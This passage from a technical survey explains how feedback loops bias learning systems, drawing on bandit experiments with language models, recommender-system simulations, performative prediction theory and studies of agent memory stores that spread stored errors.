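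Suppose Birch delivers early half the time, and many agents each give it two trial orders. An agent drops Birch if neither order arrives early. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5, so 25% of the agents drop Birch and keep an estimate of 0%. Another 25% get two early deliveries and start with an estimate of 100%, but they keep ordering and their estimates fall toward 50%. If the agents that stayed with Birch all reach the correct figure, the average estimate across all agents is 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%, even though every agent calculated its own average correctly.

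A stricter rule makes this much worse. If agents drop Birch after any two failures in a row, however long they have worked with it, 86% of them will drop it within ten orders.

The effect can occur even when the learner never drops an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner who observes two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. On average, a first estimate of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 because the ten new results dilute it, while a first estimate of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.141 across learners, and 58.7% of them have a negative estimate.

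A learner can reduce the effect by allowing for how few results it has seen. Denrell proved that ideal Bayesian learners, which combine a correct prior expectation with the evidence, have no bias on average. Most of them still end up below the prior expectation, but a minority end up far enough above it to offset this. The effect also fades if the learner keeps sampling every option, which an agent that never tries Birch again does not do.

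### How language models handle repeated choices

Researchers can test these ideas on language models with a bandit task, in which the model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a game in which they searched for gold by choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. Both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. The prompt listed the results of all earlier trips, and the models had to answer with a single letter. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices at each of four randomness settings.

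The models almost always chose X first. Under the strictest setting, which nearly removes randomness, they then mostly stuck to one planet. GPT-4.1 chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% of runs, Gemini in 95% and DeepSeek in 97%. After an unsuccessful trip under this setting, DeepSeek and Gemini changed planet only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. Between 33% and 67% of runs, depending on the model and setting, had no switches at all after a warm-up period.

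The first choice did not always decide the winner, since many runs ended up favoring Y. In one setting, DeepSeek's choices averaged an even split, but individual runs typically differed from this by about 45 points, so the average concealed how individual agents had locked in to one option. People who did a similar task in earlier research also averaged close to an even split, but they typically deviated from it by only 18 points.

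Sticking to one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally good. When X instead rewarded 75% of trips and Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of trips under the strict setting. But the models also tended to try X first, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have missed a better Y. They also had to answer with one letter, so they couldn't reason in writing, as many current agents do.

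Newer models explore badly too, but they make different mistakes. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory with 60 measurements to spend on a search among 160,000 candidates. Each reading contained random error, so a model had to choose between testing something new and rechecking a promising candidate. On an artificial set of candidates, the simplest scripted strategy used 24% of its measurements for rechecks, and a more sophisticated one used 38%. The models ranged from far too few to far too many:

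| Model | Measurements spent on rechecks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |

All five finished with a slightly worse candidate than the simplest strategy, a script. Their choices had true values of 7.62 to 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the script and a possible maximum of 8.76. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still spent most of their measurements on rechecks. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before a round, but in 78% of its searches on the artificial set it chose a candidate it had measured only once.

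The models' heavy rechecking, which looks like lock-in, happened partly because most new candidates they proposed were unusable, so they ran short of things to try. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten untried candidates, rechecking fell sharply in all three models that had done too much of it. Giving them a summary of past readings changed rechecking by at most five points. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek had tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements before they were given the list. With the list, the true value of their final choices rose by more than three units.

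*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which agents have to discover hidden rules, provides less controlled evidence. It includes a review of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. The review covers only failures, so it can't show how often the problem occurs overall.

### Exploration and its cost

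The obvious remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option to learn about it. The simplest way is to choose at random. If the purchasing agent picks a supplier by coin toss for 10% of its orders, even a supplier that it otherwise never uses will receive about 50 of every 1,000 orders. If Birch really is worse, with 25% of its deliveries late compared with 5% of Alder's, those 50 orders will cause about ten extra late deliveries. If Birch is equally good, they will cause no extra late deliveries, and the company will learn that it has a second reliable supplier. Random decisions like these can also be used to audit the agent.

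In the urn model, random patrols on 10% of days reduce the gain from 1 to 0.9 when the areas have equal crime rates, so the split returns to 50%. With rates of 10% and 11%, random patrols prevent the runaway, but A gets only about 32% of the patrols, although it has 47.6% of the crime. The records still overcount crime in the area that the officer visits more, so the department also has to correct for the number of visits.

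Turning up a model's randomness setting is a poor substitute for planned exploration. In the experiment with unequal planets, Gemini found gold on about 74 of 100 trips under the strict setting, but only 50 under the most random one. Some of its answers also became invalid.

A more selective approach is to explore where there is most to learn. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two programs for choosing job applicants to interview, using data from a Fortune 500 firm. Both updated their predictions with the results of the applicants they selected. One chose the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other ranked applicants by the most optimistic estimate the data allowed, so if two people had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher.

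| Who selected the interviewees | Share later hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Program without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Program with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration therefore lowered the hiring rate by about 5 percentage points, but the exploring program did far better than the recruiters. It also interviewed many more people from groups that were rare in the firm's records, although it was not designed to increase diversity. The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants without an interview would have fared. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' results from those of similar applicants whom the firm interviewed. A second method, which compared lenient and strict screeners, supported the main finding.

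Language model agents can also follow an established exploration method such as Thompson sampling, which Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*. Before each attempt, their agent picks one plausible account of how its surroundings work and acts as if that account were true. Afterward, it updates a written summary of what it knows and how sure it is. The agent sometimes retries an option with few results, since that option could still turn out to be good.

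They tested the method on a river with three positions, where swimming downstream earns a reward of 0.005 and reaching the top earns 1. Attempts to swim upstream often fail because of the current. An agent that used Reflexion's written lessons gave up after failed attempts and settled for the small reward. The Thompson sampling agent learned to reach the large reward when it ran on o1-mini, but not on the weaker GPT-4o. It also struggled on a longer river, even with o1-mini. Both models are old now, and a newer one might manage the longer river.

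Some exploration is hard to justify, whatever method is used. A few late boxes of paper are acceptable if the system learns from them, but a court can't release a dangerous defendant just to improve its data. In such cases, the people running the system may have to learn from differences in how existing decision-makers choose, or explore only when the options look almost equally good.

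## What recommender systems show about feedback

Recommender systems choose which films, products or posts people see, and they too learn mostly about the options they show. Their feedback loops resemble an agent's in some ways. Researchers have studied these loops with simulations, mathematics and tests on real users.

### From a list of films to the next model

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into three stages. The service collects people's clicks, purchases and ratings, trains a model on them, and uses the model to pick what people see next. If the service never shows people a film and they don't search for it, they can't click on it, so the next model has no clicks from which to learn that they would have liked it.

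Recommender systems are subject to exposure bias because a missing click may mean that someone dislikes a film or that they never saw it. If the model treats every missing click as a dislike, it will rank hidden films low and keep them hidden.

Position bias is people's tendency to choose items near the top of a list, regardless of relevance. Suppose everyone sees the same two equally appealing films, but 10% of people click the first and 5% click the second. Dividing clicks by displays still makes the first film look twice as good, whereas dividing crimes found by visits would have corrected the records in the urn model of police patrols. The service also has to allow for position, for example by swapping the order of the films for some viewers.

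Popularity bias means that a service recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. A film with 10% of all views might fill 30% of the recommendation slots, attract more clicks and look even more popular in the next round. The same loop can also be useful when it brings a high-quality item to more people, as Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. It is hard to tell how much of an item's popularity comes from its quality and how much from the system.

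### Films that everyone accepts

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of a recommender system's feedback loop. They started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each round, an algorithm gave every user a list of films, the simulated users picked some, and their picks joined the data for the next round. The researchers tested three algorithms. One recommended the most popular films, one relied on the ratings of similar users, and one, called BPR, learned hidden factors that explained people's choices.

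With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank. Both changes were strongest with BPR, although it had started with fairly wide coverage.

The loop had more effect on women, who made up 28% of the users and had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. The genre mix in their profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's profiles did. It also moved closer to the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. These changes were in the simulated records, so they don't show that anyone's taste changed.

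The simulated users' chance of accepting a film depended only on its rank, so a fan of westerns would accept a top-ranked romance as readily as a top-ranked western. The program then generated a rating from the user's average rating, the film's average rating and random noise. Since the users' tastes could not correct a bad list, the simulation is close to a worst case.

Mansoury and colleagues also give an algebraic argument for amplification. If users add *K* recommended films to *N* existing ratings, and those films are on average *θ* more popular than the ones already rated, average popularity rises by *Kθ*/(*N* + *K*). If each of the 6,040 users added one film, the rise would be only 0.6% of *θ*. But the argument assumes that *θ* is always positive, so it doesn't prove that every algorithm favors popular films.

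### Users with tastes of their own

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user consumed one item per round and never repeated one. Users could judge nearly all of an item's value to them in advance, but they favored items near the top of the list. To be chosen over the first item, the second had to look about 1.7 times as good, and the tenth about 6.3 times.

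Ten new items arrived each round. The researchers either trained each algorithm once or, after ten starting rounds, retrained it in each of the next 90. They paired each user with the user most similar to them and measured how much the pair's choices overlapped. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so the researchers compared this overlap with what the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

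After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, all four realistic algorithms kept users more similar than ideal, without making them better off. The users who got the least value from their items were generally those whose choices had become most alike. Most of this would not have appeared in a test with only one round of training.

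### Users whose tastes change

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations change people's interests. In their simulation, the more a user liked an item, the more likely they were to click it. A click changed their interest in the item by a small step, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The program drew each item's step at random, and about half the steps were negative, so clicking those items reduced interest. Jiang and colleagues call the loop degenerate if interest moves away from its starting point without limit.

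The system had 100 items and displayed five at a time for 5,000 steps. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its choices to about five items. Better information sped up this narrowing, and the recommender with knowledge of which items would gain interest fastest degenerated most quickly.

When a recommender knew the user's current interests, a little random exploration made those interests become extreme faster, because the recommender found items that were even better at reinforcing themselves. Only larger amounts of exploration slowed this down, and even purely random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests. By contrast, if the purchasing agent tries Birch, the trial improves its estimate of Birch's quality without changing that quality.

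Increasing the number of items in proportion to time worked better. It stopped degeneration in the random recommender and two that explored systematically, but not in the two that started with information about the user's interests or how those interests would change.

Jiang and colleagues also analyze a simpler model, in which *b* and *k* are constants:

next interest = *b* + (1 + *k*) × present interest

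This is the earlier loop equation with *d* = *b* and *g* = 1 + *k*. If the gain is between 0 and 1, interest settles no matter what the recommender does. If it is above 1, interest in an item that the service keeps showing will almost always become extreme, and the recommender can only change how quickly this happens. The outcome therefore depends on how real people respond, which a simulation can't measure.

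### Experiments with real viewers

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on how people respond to recommendations, with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers changed the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes". More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on people's attitudes. The researchers included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the earlier simulation.

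This is good evidence against a rapid change in political attitudes, but weaker evidence about slow changes, since participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also warned that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. Such experiments could miss a loop that changed people by a tiny amount each day, though that is no reason to assume one exists.

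The experiments also cast little doubt on the first two simulations, in which users' tastes never changed. The recommendations still became narrower because the algorithm kept learning from data it had helped to produce.

Other field evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens in which both the films recommended and the films chosen became less diverse over time. This fits the simulations, but people's viewing might have narrowed even without a recommender. They also cite a study of Facebook in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Overall, the evidence that recommenders can narrow what people see is stronger than the evidence that they quickly change what people think. How much retraining adds in real services is still uncertain.

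### When a prediction changes what it predicts

If a service predicts that someone will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, they are more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They write *θ* for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once people use the model. Repeated retraining then means:

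*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average error on data from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Each model therefore learns from a world that the previous model helped to shape.

A version of the paper's coin-toss example makes this easier to follow. Suppose that, without any influence, viewers choose a thriller over a comedy 52% of the time, a lean of 2 points. The service displays thrillers more prominently when it predicts a larger lean, and each predicted point adds 0.4 points to the real lean. After each retraining:

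next predicted lean = 2 + 0.4 × present predicted lean

Starting from zero, the prediction rises to 2.0, 2.8 and 3.1 points, and settles at 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3. This is *d*/(1 − *g*) again, with a loop gain of 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call the final model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces yields the same model.

For more complicated models, convergence depends on three quantities:

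- *ε*, how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit
- *β*, how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction and force with which training adjusts the model
- *γ*, how sharply the error curves upward around the best settings

If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain that each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If the ratio is 0.5, for example, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

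The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. A ratio below 1 rules out a runaway. At 1 or above, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

A model can be stable without being good. In the film example, the stable model correctly predicts a lean of 3.3 points, but the service created 1.3 of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. If the company checked its model against new viewing records, it would find nothing wrong.

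The stable model may not have the lowest error. Under the paper's formula, average squared error in this example is lowest when the model predicts a lean of 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10 points. That prediction raises the real lean to only 6 points, but the error is still slightly lower than the stable model's because more lopsided choices are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning what people would have chosen anyway.

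Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the stable and lowest-error models are close together when the model has little influence on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, even if the predictions affect them, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

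### Which remedies have faced real users

In their systematic review, Stoecker and colleagues looked for remedies that researchers had tested in a loop with model updates. Only 24 of the 347 papers they screened qualified, and 22 of these were about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests, and three used both. In an A/B test, some users get the changed system while others keep the old one.

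The ten live tests included planned exploration in advertising, a correction for position bias in an app store, and new weights for logged data in video and news services. Another test adjusted a video service's final lists to reduce popularity bias. Seven of the ten measured only performance, such as click rates. The other three measured fairness, either alone or alongside performance.

A remedy that raises clicks may not have weakened the feedback loop. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that maximized clicks in the long run also degenerated fastest. An A/B test can also mislead if both versions share their records, a problem the Los Angeles police trial also had.

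A remedy can work at first and fail later, as happened in simulations that Stoecker and colleagues cite. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that a single correction leaves the feedback in place, so the same disparity can build up again.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe two ways to address the loop itself. A service can show some items at random to collect less biased data, which is effective but makes recommendations worse and reduces profits. It can also use reinforcement learning to balance exploration against immediate clicks, but such systems are hard to train and test. Simulation tools such as *T-RECS* (2021) exist, but none is widely used, so results from different papers are difficult to compare.

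### How far the comparison with agents goes

A recommender's feedback loop includes people, who can ignore a suggestion, search for something else or leave the service. The purchasing agent's memory loop can run entirely inside one program, because the agent grades, stores and rereads its own orders. Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users, who accept films by rank alone, may therefore be a better model of an agent that trusts its own records than of real viewers. The experiments with models that reason before answering suggest that not every agent trusts its records.

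A million clicks on a recommender system are a biased sample of many people's judgments, but 500 orders from Alder may be one agent's judgment repeated 500 times. The agent shouldn't treat those orders as the choices of 500 independent buyers.

Chance also affects an agent more while its memory store is still small. A recommender can learn from users who disagree with each other, but the agent may have records of only a few similar tasks, all of which it handled the same way.

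Exposure bias is weaker for the agent in one respect, because the agent can read both suppliers' prices before every order, while a viewer sees only the films on the list. But the agent still learns about late deliveries only from the supplier it chose.

Retrieval is the part of an agent most like a recommender, because a memory with a low rank has little chance to prove useful. A check for exposure or position bias in an agent should therefore cover which memories it reads, as well as which suppliers it picks.

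The condition for convergence is harder to transfer because nobody has a practical way to calculate *β* and *γ* for a language model that reads old episodes. The basic theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but an agent's choices can change as its memory fills up. Old records may help steady a loop, since Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that also retraining on data from earlier versions of the model can reach a stable point in a broader class of problems. But a stable agent could still favor Alder for no good reason. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a specific case often has a simpler solution than the general theory offers. For the purchasing agent, shuffling the catalogue would be an obvious first step.

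Feedback effects are easier to measure in agents than in recommenders, because a company can run two copies of its agent, one with its memories and one without, and give them the same orders. Nobody can observe what a person would have watched without YouTube's recommendations. To estimate this, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and Watts, 2024) compared bots that imitated real users with bots that followed fixed rules.

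Those copies need to run for many rounds, since Chaney and colleagues found little lasting effect after a single round of training. They also advise services to log information about the recommender alongside what people do. For an agent, that would mean recording which episodes it retrieved and the order in which suppliers appeared. If the log contains only "Alder, success", nobody can later tell whether the agent was responding to delivery times, the catalogue or its own past orders.

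## Copying past episodes from memory

When an employee asks for forty boxes of paper, the purchasing agent's prompt may include four old requests, each followed by the order the agent placed. These episodes serve as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate. If all four orders went to Alder, the new one probably will too.

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new request resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this "experience following". For an agent that writes code, they measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarized code.

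Similar questions often have similar answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy. Experiments that change the memory but not the task provide better evidence. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compared agents with and without retrieved episodes, using five models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 families. Episodes that were wrong for the task changed the agents' actions early on, and repeated exposure strengthened the effect. Agents that followed a wrong episode had difficulty recovering. *StateWise* (2026) put an error in a single record and kept everything else the same. The error substantially reduced performance and led to unsafe actions. Deleting the record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task.

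### Which episodes to store

If agents copy their episodes, the quality of the store matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues tested this with three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks on a network from 34 possible types. Each agent worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under four storage rules:

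- keep a fixed memory of 100 to 180 starting examples
- store every finished task
- store a task if a language model judges it successful
- store a task only if it passes a comparison with the right answer, which stood in for a human reviewer

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
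| Model decides | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Compare with the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave the worst result for all three agents. The health records agent ended up with 2,411 episodes and did far worse than with 1,012 checked ones. Letting a model decide which episodes to store helped this agent a lot, but made the driving agent worse than storing nothing new. Such a filter lets some wrong episodes through, at a rate that Asadolahi and colleagues call the grader's leniency.

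To measure how much the stored errors mattered, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples, but replaced its old paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better. Under the two looser rules, the gap between the normal and corrected versions widened as the agent worked, which suggests that errors were building up. Under the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the normal version was slightly ahead.

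The base model in most of these experiments was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It failed most of the health records tasks under every rule, so storing everything filled the memory mostly with wrong answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on the driving task, but a more accurate agent would have fewer errors to copy.

More recent results are more favorable to memory. Wang and colleagues tested three newer models on three sets of tasks, giving the agents stored episodes with their actual outcomes. These agents did better than agents without this memory in all nine combinations, and the average success rate rose from 40.6% to 53.5%. On simulated household tasks, Gemma 4's success rate rose from 72.7% to 96.0%. So keeping failed episodes can be harmless or even useful, at least when the record includes their actual outcomes.

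### Which episodes to delete

Xiong and colleagues also tested two ways to delete stored episodes. The first removes those the agent has rarely or never retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks. With strict storage, this shrank the health records store from 1,012 episodes to 302 without reducing accuracy.

The second rule removes an episode if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and did badly on average when using it. With strict checks, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network security. Most of the deleted episodes had looked relevant because the old request resembled the new one, but the old solution didn't fit. Using both rules gave 42.9% accuracy on health records with only 248 episodes.

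When a language model judged the results instead, the second rule reduced accuracy on network security from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same judge had already decided what to store, so its mistakes now affected what the agent lost as well.

Judging an episode by later results is also unreliable because, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoMeRL*, an agent usually retrieves several episodes at once and gets a single result. A useless episode can earn credit because a useful one was retrieved with it, or because the task was easy. Retrieving it more often makes its score more precise but doesn't show what the episode itself contributed. The purchasing agent has this problem because nearly all paper orders succeed whichever supplier it picks. An old order from Alder would keep its high score, so deleting episodes with poor results would not remove the skew.

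### A store that only grows

Storage and deletion rules control how many errors an agent can copy, but not what happens to the errors that remain. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues studied what happens to those errors in a memory store that never deletes anything.

The experiment used invented facts, such as a figure for a company named Baldrix Holdings, so that no model could already know the answer. The store began with ten records, of which either one or nine contained a false figure that differed from the true one by a single digit. At each step, the program picked eight records at random, asked the model the question and added its answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store held 160 records. The model received no warning that records might be wrong.

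One new record changes the false share by an amount that depends on the size of the store. If nine of ten records are false, another false one raises the share from 90% to 10/11, or 90.9%, while a true one lowers it to 9/11, or 81.8%. On average:

change in false share = (*q* − *f*)/(*n* + 1)

Here *f* is the current share of records that are false, *n* is the number of records, and *q* is the chance that the agent's next answer is false. The false share tends to rise when *q* is larger than *f*.

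The value of *q* depends on the copy probability, the chance that the agent gives a false answer when a given number of the retrieved records are false. Chen and colleagues measured this probability directly by counting the false records in each prompt and checking whether the answer was false.

For an agent that reads eight records at a time, they derived a threshold copy probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. Suppose 1% of the records in a large store are false. About 8% of random sets of eight will then contain a false record. If the agent copies a lone false record one time in eight, about 1% of its new answers will be false, so the share of false records stays the same and the loop gain is 1. Errors spread if the copy probability is higher and die out if it is lower.

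Chen and colleagues then tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities. It correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. Knowing a fact made the models less likely to copy a false record, but did not prevent it. When every retrieved record was false, they copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

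### Mostly true or mostly false

The stores rarely ended with an even mix. Of 220 runs that started with nine false records out of ten, 39 ended with at most 31% false, 173 with at least 51%, and eight in between. The first group averaged 16% false and the second 95%, so few runs ended near the overall average.

Two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B show how this happens. In each, seven of the first eight records it read were false. In one run, the model still gave the true answer, and went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps. In the other, it gave the false answer and repeated it 146 times.

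The clusters depend on the agent becoming more likely to copy falsehoods as it sees more of them. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model's answers with random answers that were false 30% of the time, whatever the records contained, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range.

Even when only one record in ten was false at the start, Gemma's store ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs. Larger models had the same problem. Starting from nine false records, Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 runs and GPT-4o's in 14 of 20, although the researchers had predicted less than half. Both models are now old, and current ones might resist better.

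The average direction of change can also be a poor predictor of how a store ends up. In the runs that started at 90% false, four of the five smaller models gave false answers less than 90% of the time at first, so their stores should have improved on average, but most still ended up mostly false. A simulation based on the full set of copy probabilities predicted outcomes better and ranked the models correctly, but only when the researchers had measured those probabilities on many topics. With data from three topics, it predicted that Gemma's store would end mostly false in 8.5% of runs, when the real figure was 68%.

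### Why early correction worked better

Suppose a company can check only 15 of the agent's next 150 records. Chen and colleagues started with a store in which 90% of the records were false, and tested when checking would help most by adding 15 true records at the start, at regular intervals or at the end.

| When the true records were added | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| First 15 steps | 20% |
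| Spread evenly | 33% |
| Last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, reduces the false share from 90% to 36% (9/25). If the store already holds 145 records and 90% are false, the same 15 reduce the share only to about 82%. Early corrections also affect what the agent reads, and therefore writes, in all the remaining steps, while late corrections have few steps left to influence.

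These percentages are rough because each comes from only 15 runs. In the larger experiment, the uncorrected store ended mostly false in about four out of five runs, well above the 47% here. But the schedules ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the comparison with more corrections and 220 runs per schedule. In 12 of the 15 original uncorrected runs, the direction of change after two steps predicted the outcome. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the outcome was settled so early.

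The advantage of early checks also depends on the facts staying the same. If Birch hires better drivers in June, checks from January won't reveal it.

### A filter that protected the errors

A natural safeguard is to reject answers that disagree with existing records. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version that stored a new answer only if it matched the majority of the records the agent had just read.

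In all five models, the filter helped or made no difference when the store started mostly true, and did harm or made no difference when it started mostly false. In a separate test of three models with mostly false stores, the filter raised the average final share of false records from 73%, 75% and 93% to 99.4% in all three. Once false records were in the majority, the filter accepted more of them and rejected the corrections. Some models were better than others at resisting falsehoods, but this no longer mattered because their true answers never entered the store.

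A similar filter on the purchasing agent could treat an order to Birch as an anomaly because the last hundred orders went to Alder. Agreement with stored records is useful evidence only if those records are reliable. More advanced filters also consider other signals, such as how recent or novel a record is, and this experiment doesn't show whether they would fail too.

Labeling each record with its source wasn't a reliable remedy either. With the labels, one model's copy probability fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. A label can help a model separate true records from false ones only if it is correlated with whether they are true, and "written by the agent" may be only weakly correlated.

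Even a badly contaminated store contained some true records, since nothing was ever deleted, so a drop in accuracy didn't mean that the information was gone. When the researchers asked the same question eight times with different random records, the right answer often appeared at least once. In stores that were at least half false, at least one of the eight answers was right about 38 percentage points more often than a single answer was.

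### Planted errors and random retrieval

These experiments exaggerate the risk in some ways. The researchers planted the first falsehood, made it plausible and gave the agent no outside evidence except in the correction tests. The models copied unanimous false records every time when the facts were invented, but only 70% of the time for the real facts they knew least well. Nobody has shown how often this happens in memory stores in real use.

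Random retrieval is a bigger limitation, because most agents retrieve the records most similar to the request. When one record in ten was false at the start, Chen and colleagues found that switching to similarity ranking cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, the switch raised that share from 93% to 100%. The test covered only two models, with ten runs per model for each starting condition, but the drop from 53% to 3% is very large.

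In a preliminary check, ranked retrieval returned the same eight records at each of 59 consecutive steps. Because the agent kept reading the same evidence, the outcome depended mostly on the store's initial state. With random retrieval, errors had more chances to spread in a good store, as did correct information in a bad one.

Similarity ranking did not help the agent find the true records either, because the search compared each record with the question, and the error was in the answer. None of the three ranking methods the researchers checked could reliably distinguish true records from false ones. Likewise, if the purchasing agent searched for "forty boxes of paper", it would find similar orders without checking whether Alder was a good choice.

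### Stores that replace their records

Some agents overwrite old records. Yang and colleagues give each type of task four slots, two for successes and two for failures, and update or replace their contents as new episodes arrive.

Suppose that in each round a fraction *c* of the good records go bad and a fraction *r* of the bad ones get corrected. The bad share stops changing when the two flows are equal:

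*c* × (good share) = *r* × (bad share)

bad share = *c*/(*c* + *r*)

If 2% of good records go bad and 8% of bad ones get corrected, the store settles at 20% bad, whether it starts with all good records or all bad ones. Unlike in the growing store, early luck has no lasting effect. Yang and colleagues proved that the long-run share of bad records is at most *c*/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is the highest possible rate at which good records go bad and *r* is the lowest possible rate at which bad ones get corrected.

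*Darwinian Memory* (2026) reached a similar result for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Flawed plans enter the store when the agent makes a mistake and leave when a check catches them during reuse. In this model, more exploration makes the store settle faster but doesn't change the final balance of good and bad plans.

These results are reassuring only if correction still works when many records are bad. If the agent copies bad records, *c* will rise with the share of bad records, and that share may settle much higher. If the agent also uses its own records to judge what needs correcting, *r* may fall.

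Replacing old memories can also destroy useful evidence. *AMBER* (2026) studied web-browsing agents after a website rejected one of their actions. Agents that overwrote their memory still had a record of the rejection after two steps in only 26% of runs, and after five steps in fewer than 1%. They repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

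Rewriting a memory doesn't always remove its errors either. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that rewrote a summary of its progress after every action. Some false claims remained in the summary even after the agent had seen evidence against them. This example comes from a single run, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Models retrained on their own output

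A company could also retrain the model itself on the agent's past orders. Researchers have studied an extreme version of this loop, in which each new model learns from text or images that the previous one produced. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews early work, including papers by Shumailov, Alemohammad and their colleagues, which found that this repeated training can erase rare cases and reduce variety, an effect known as model collapse.

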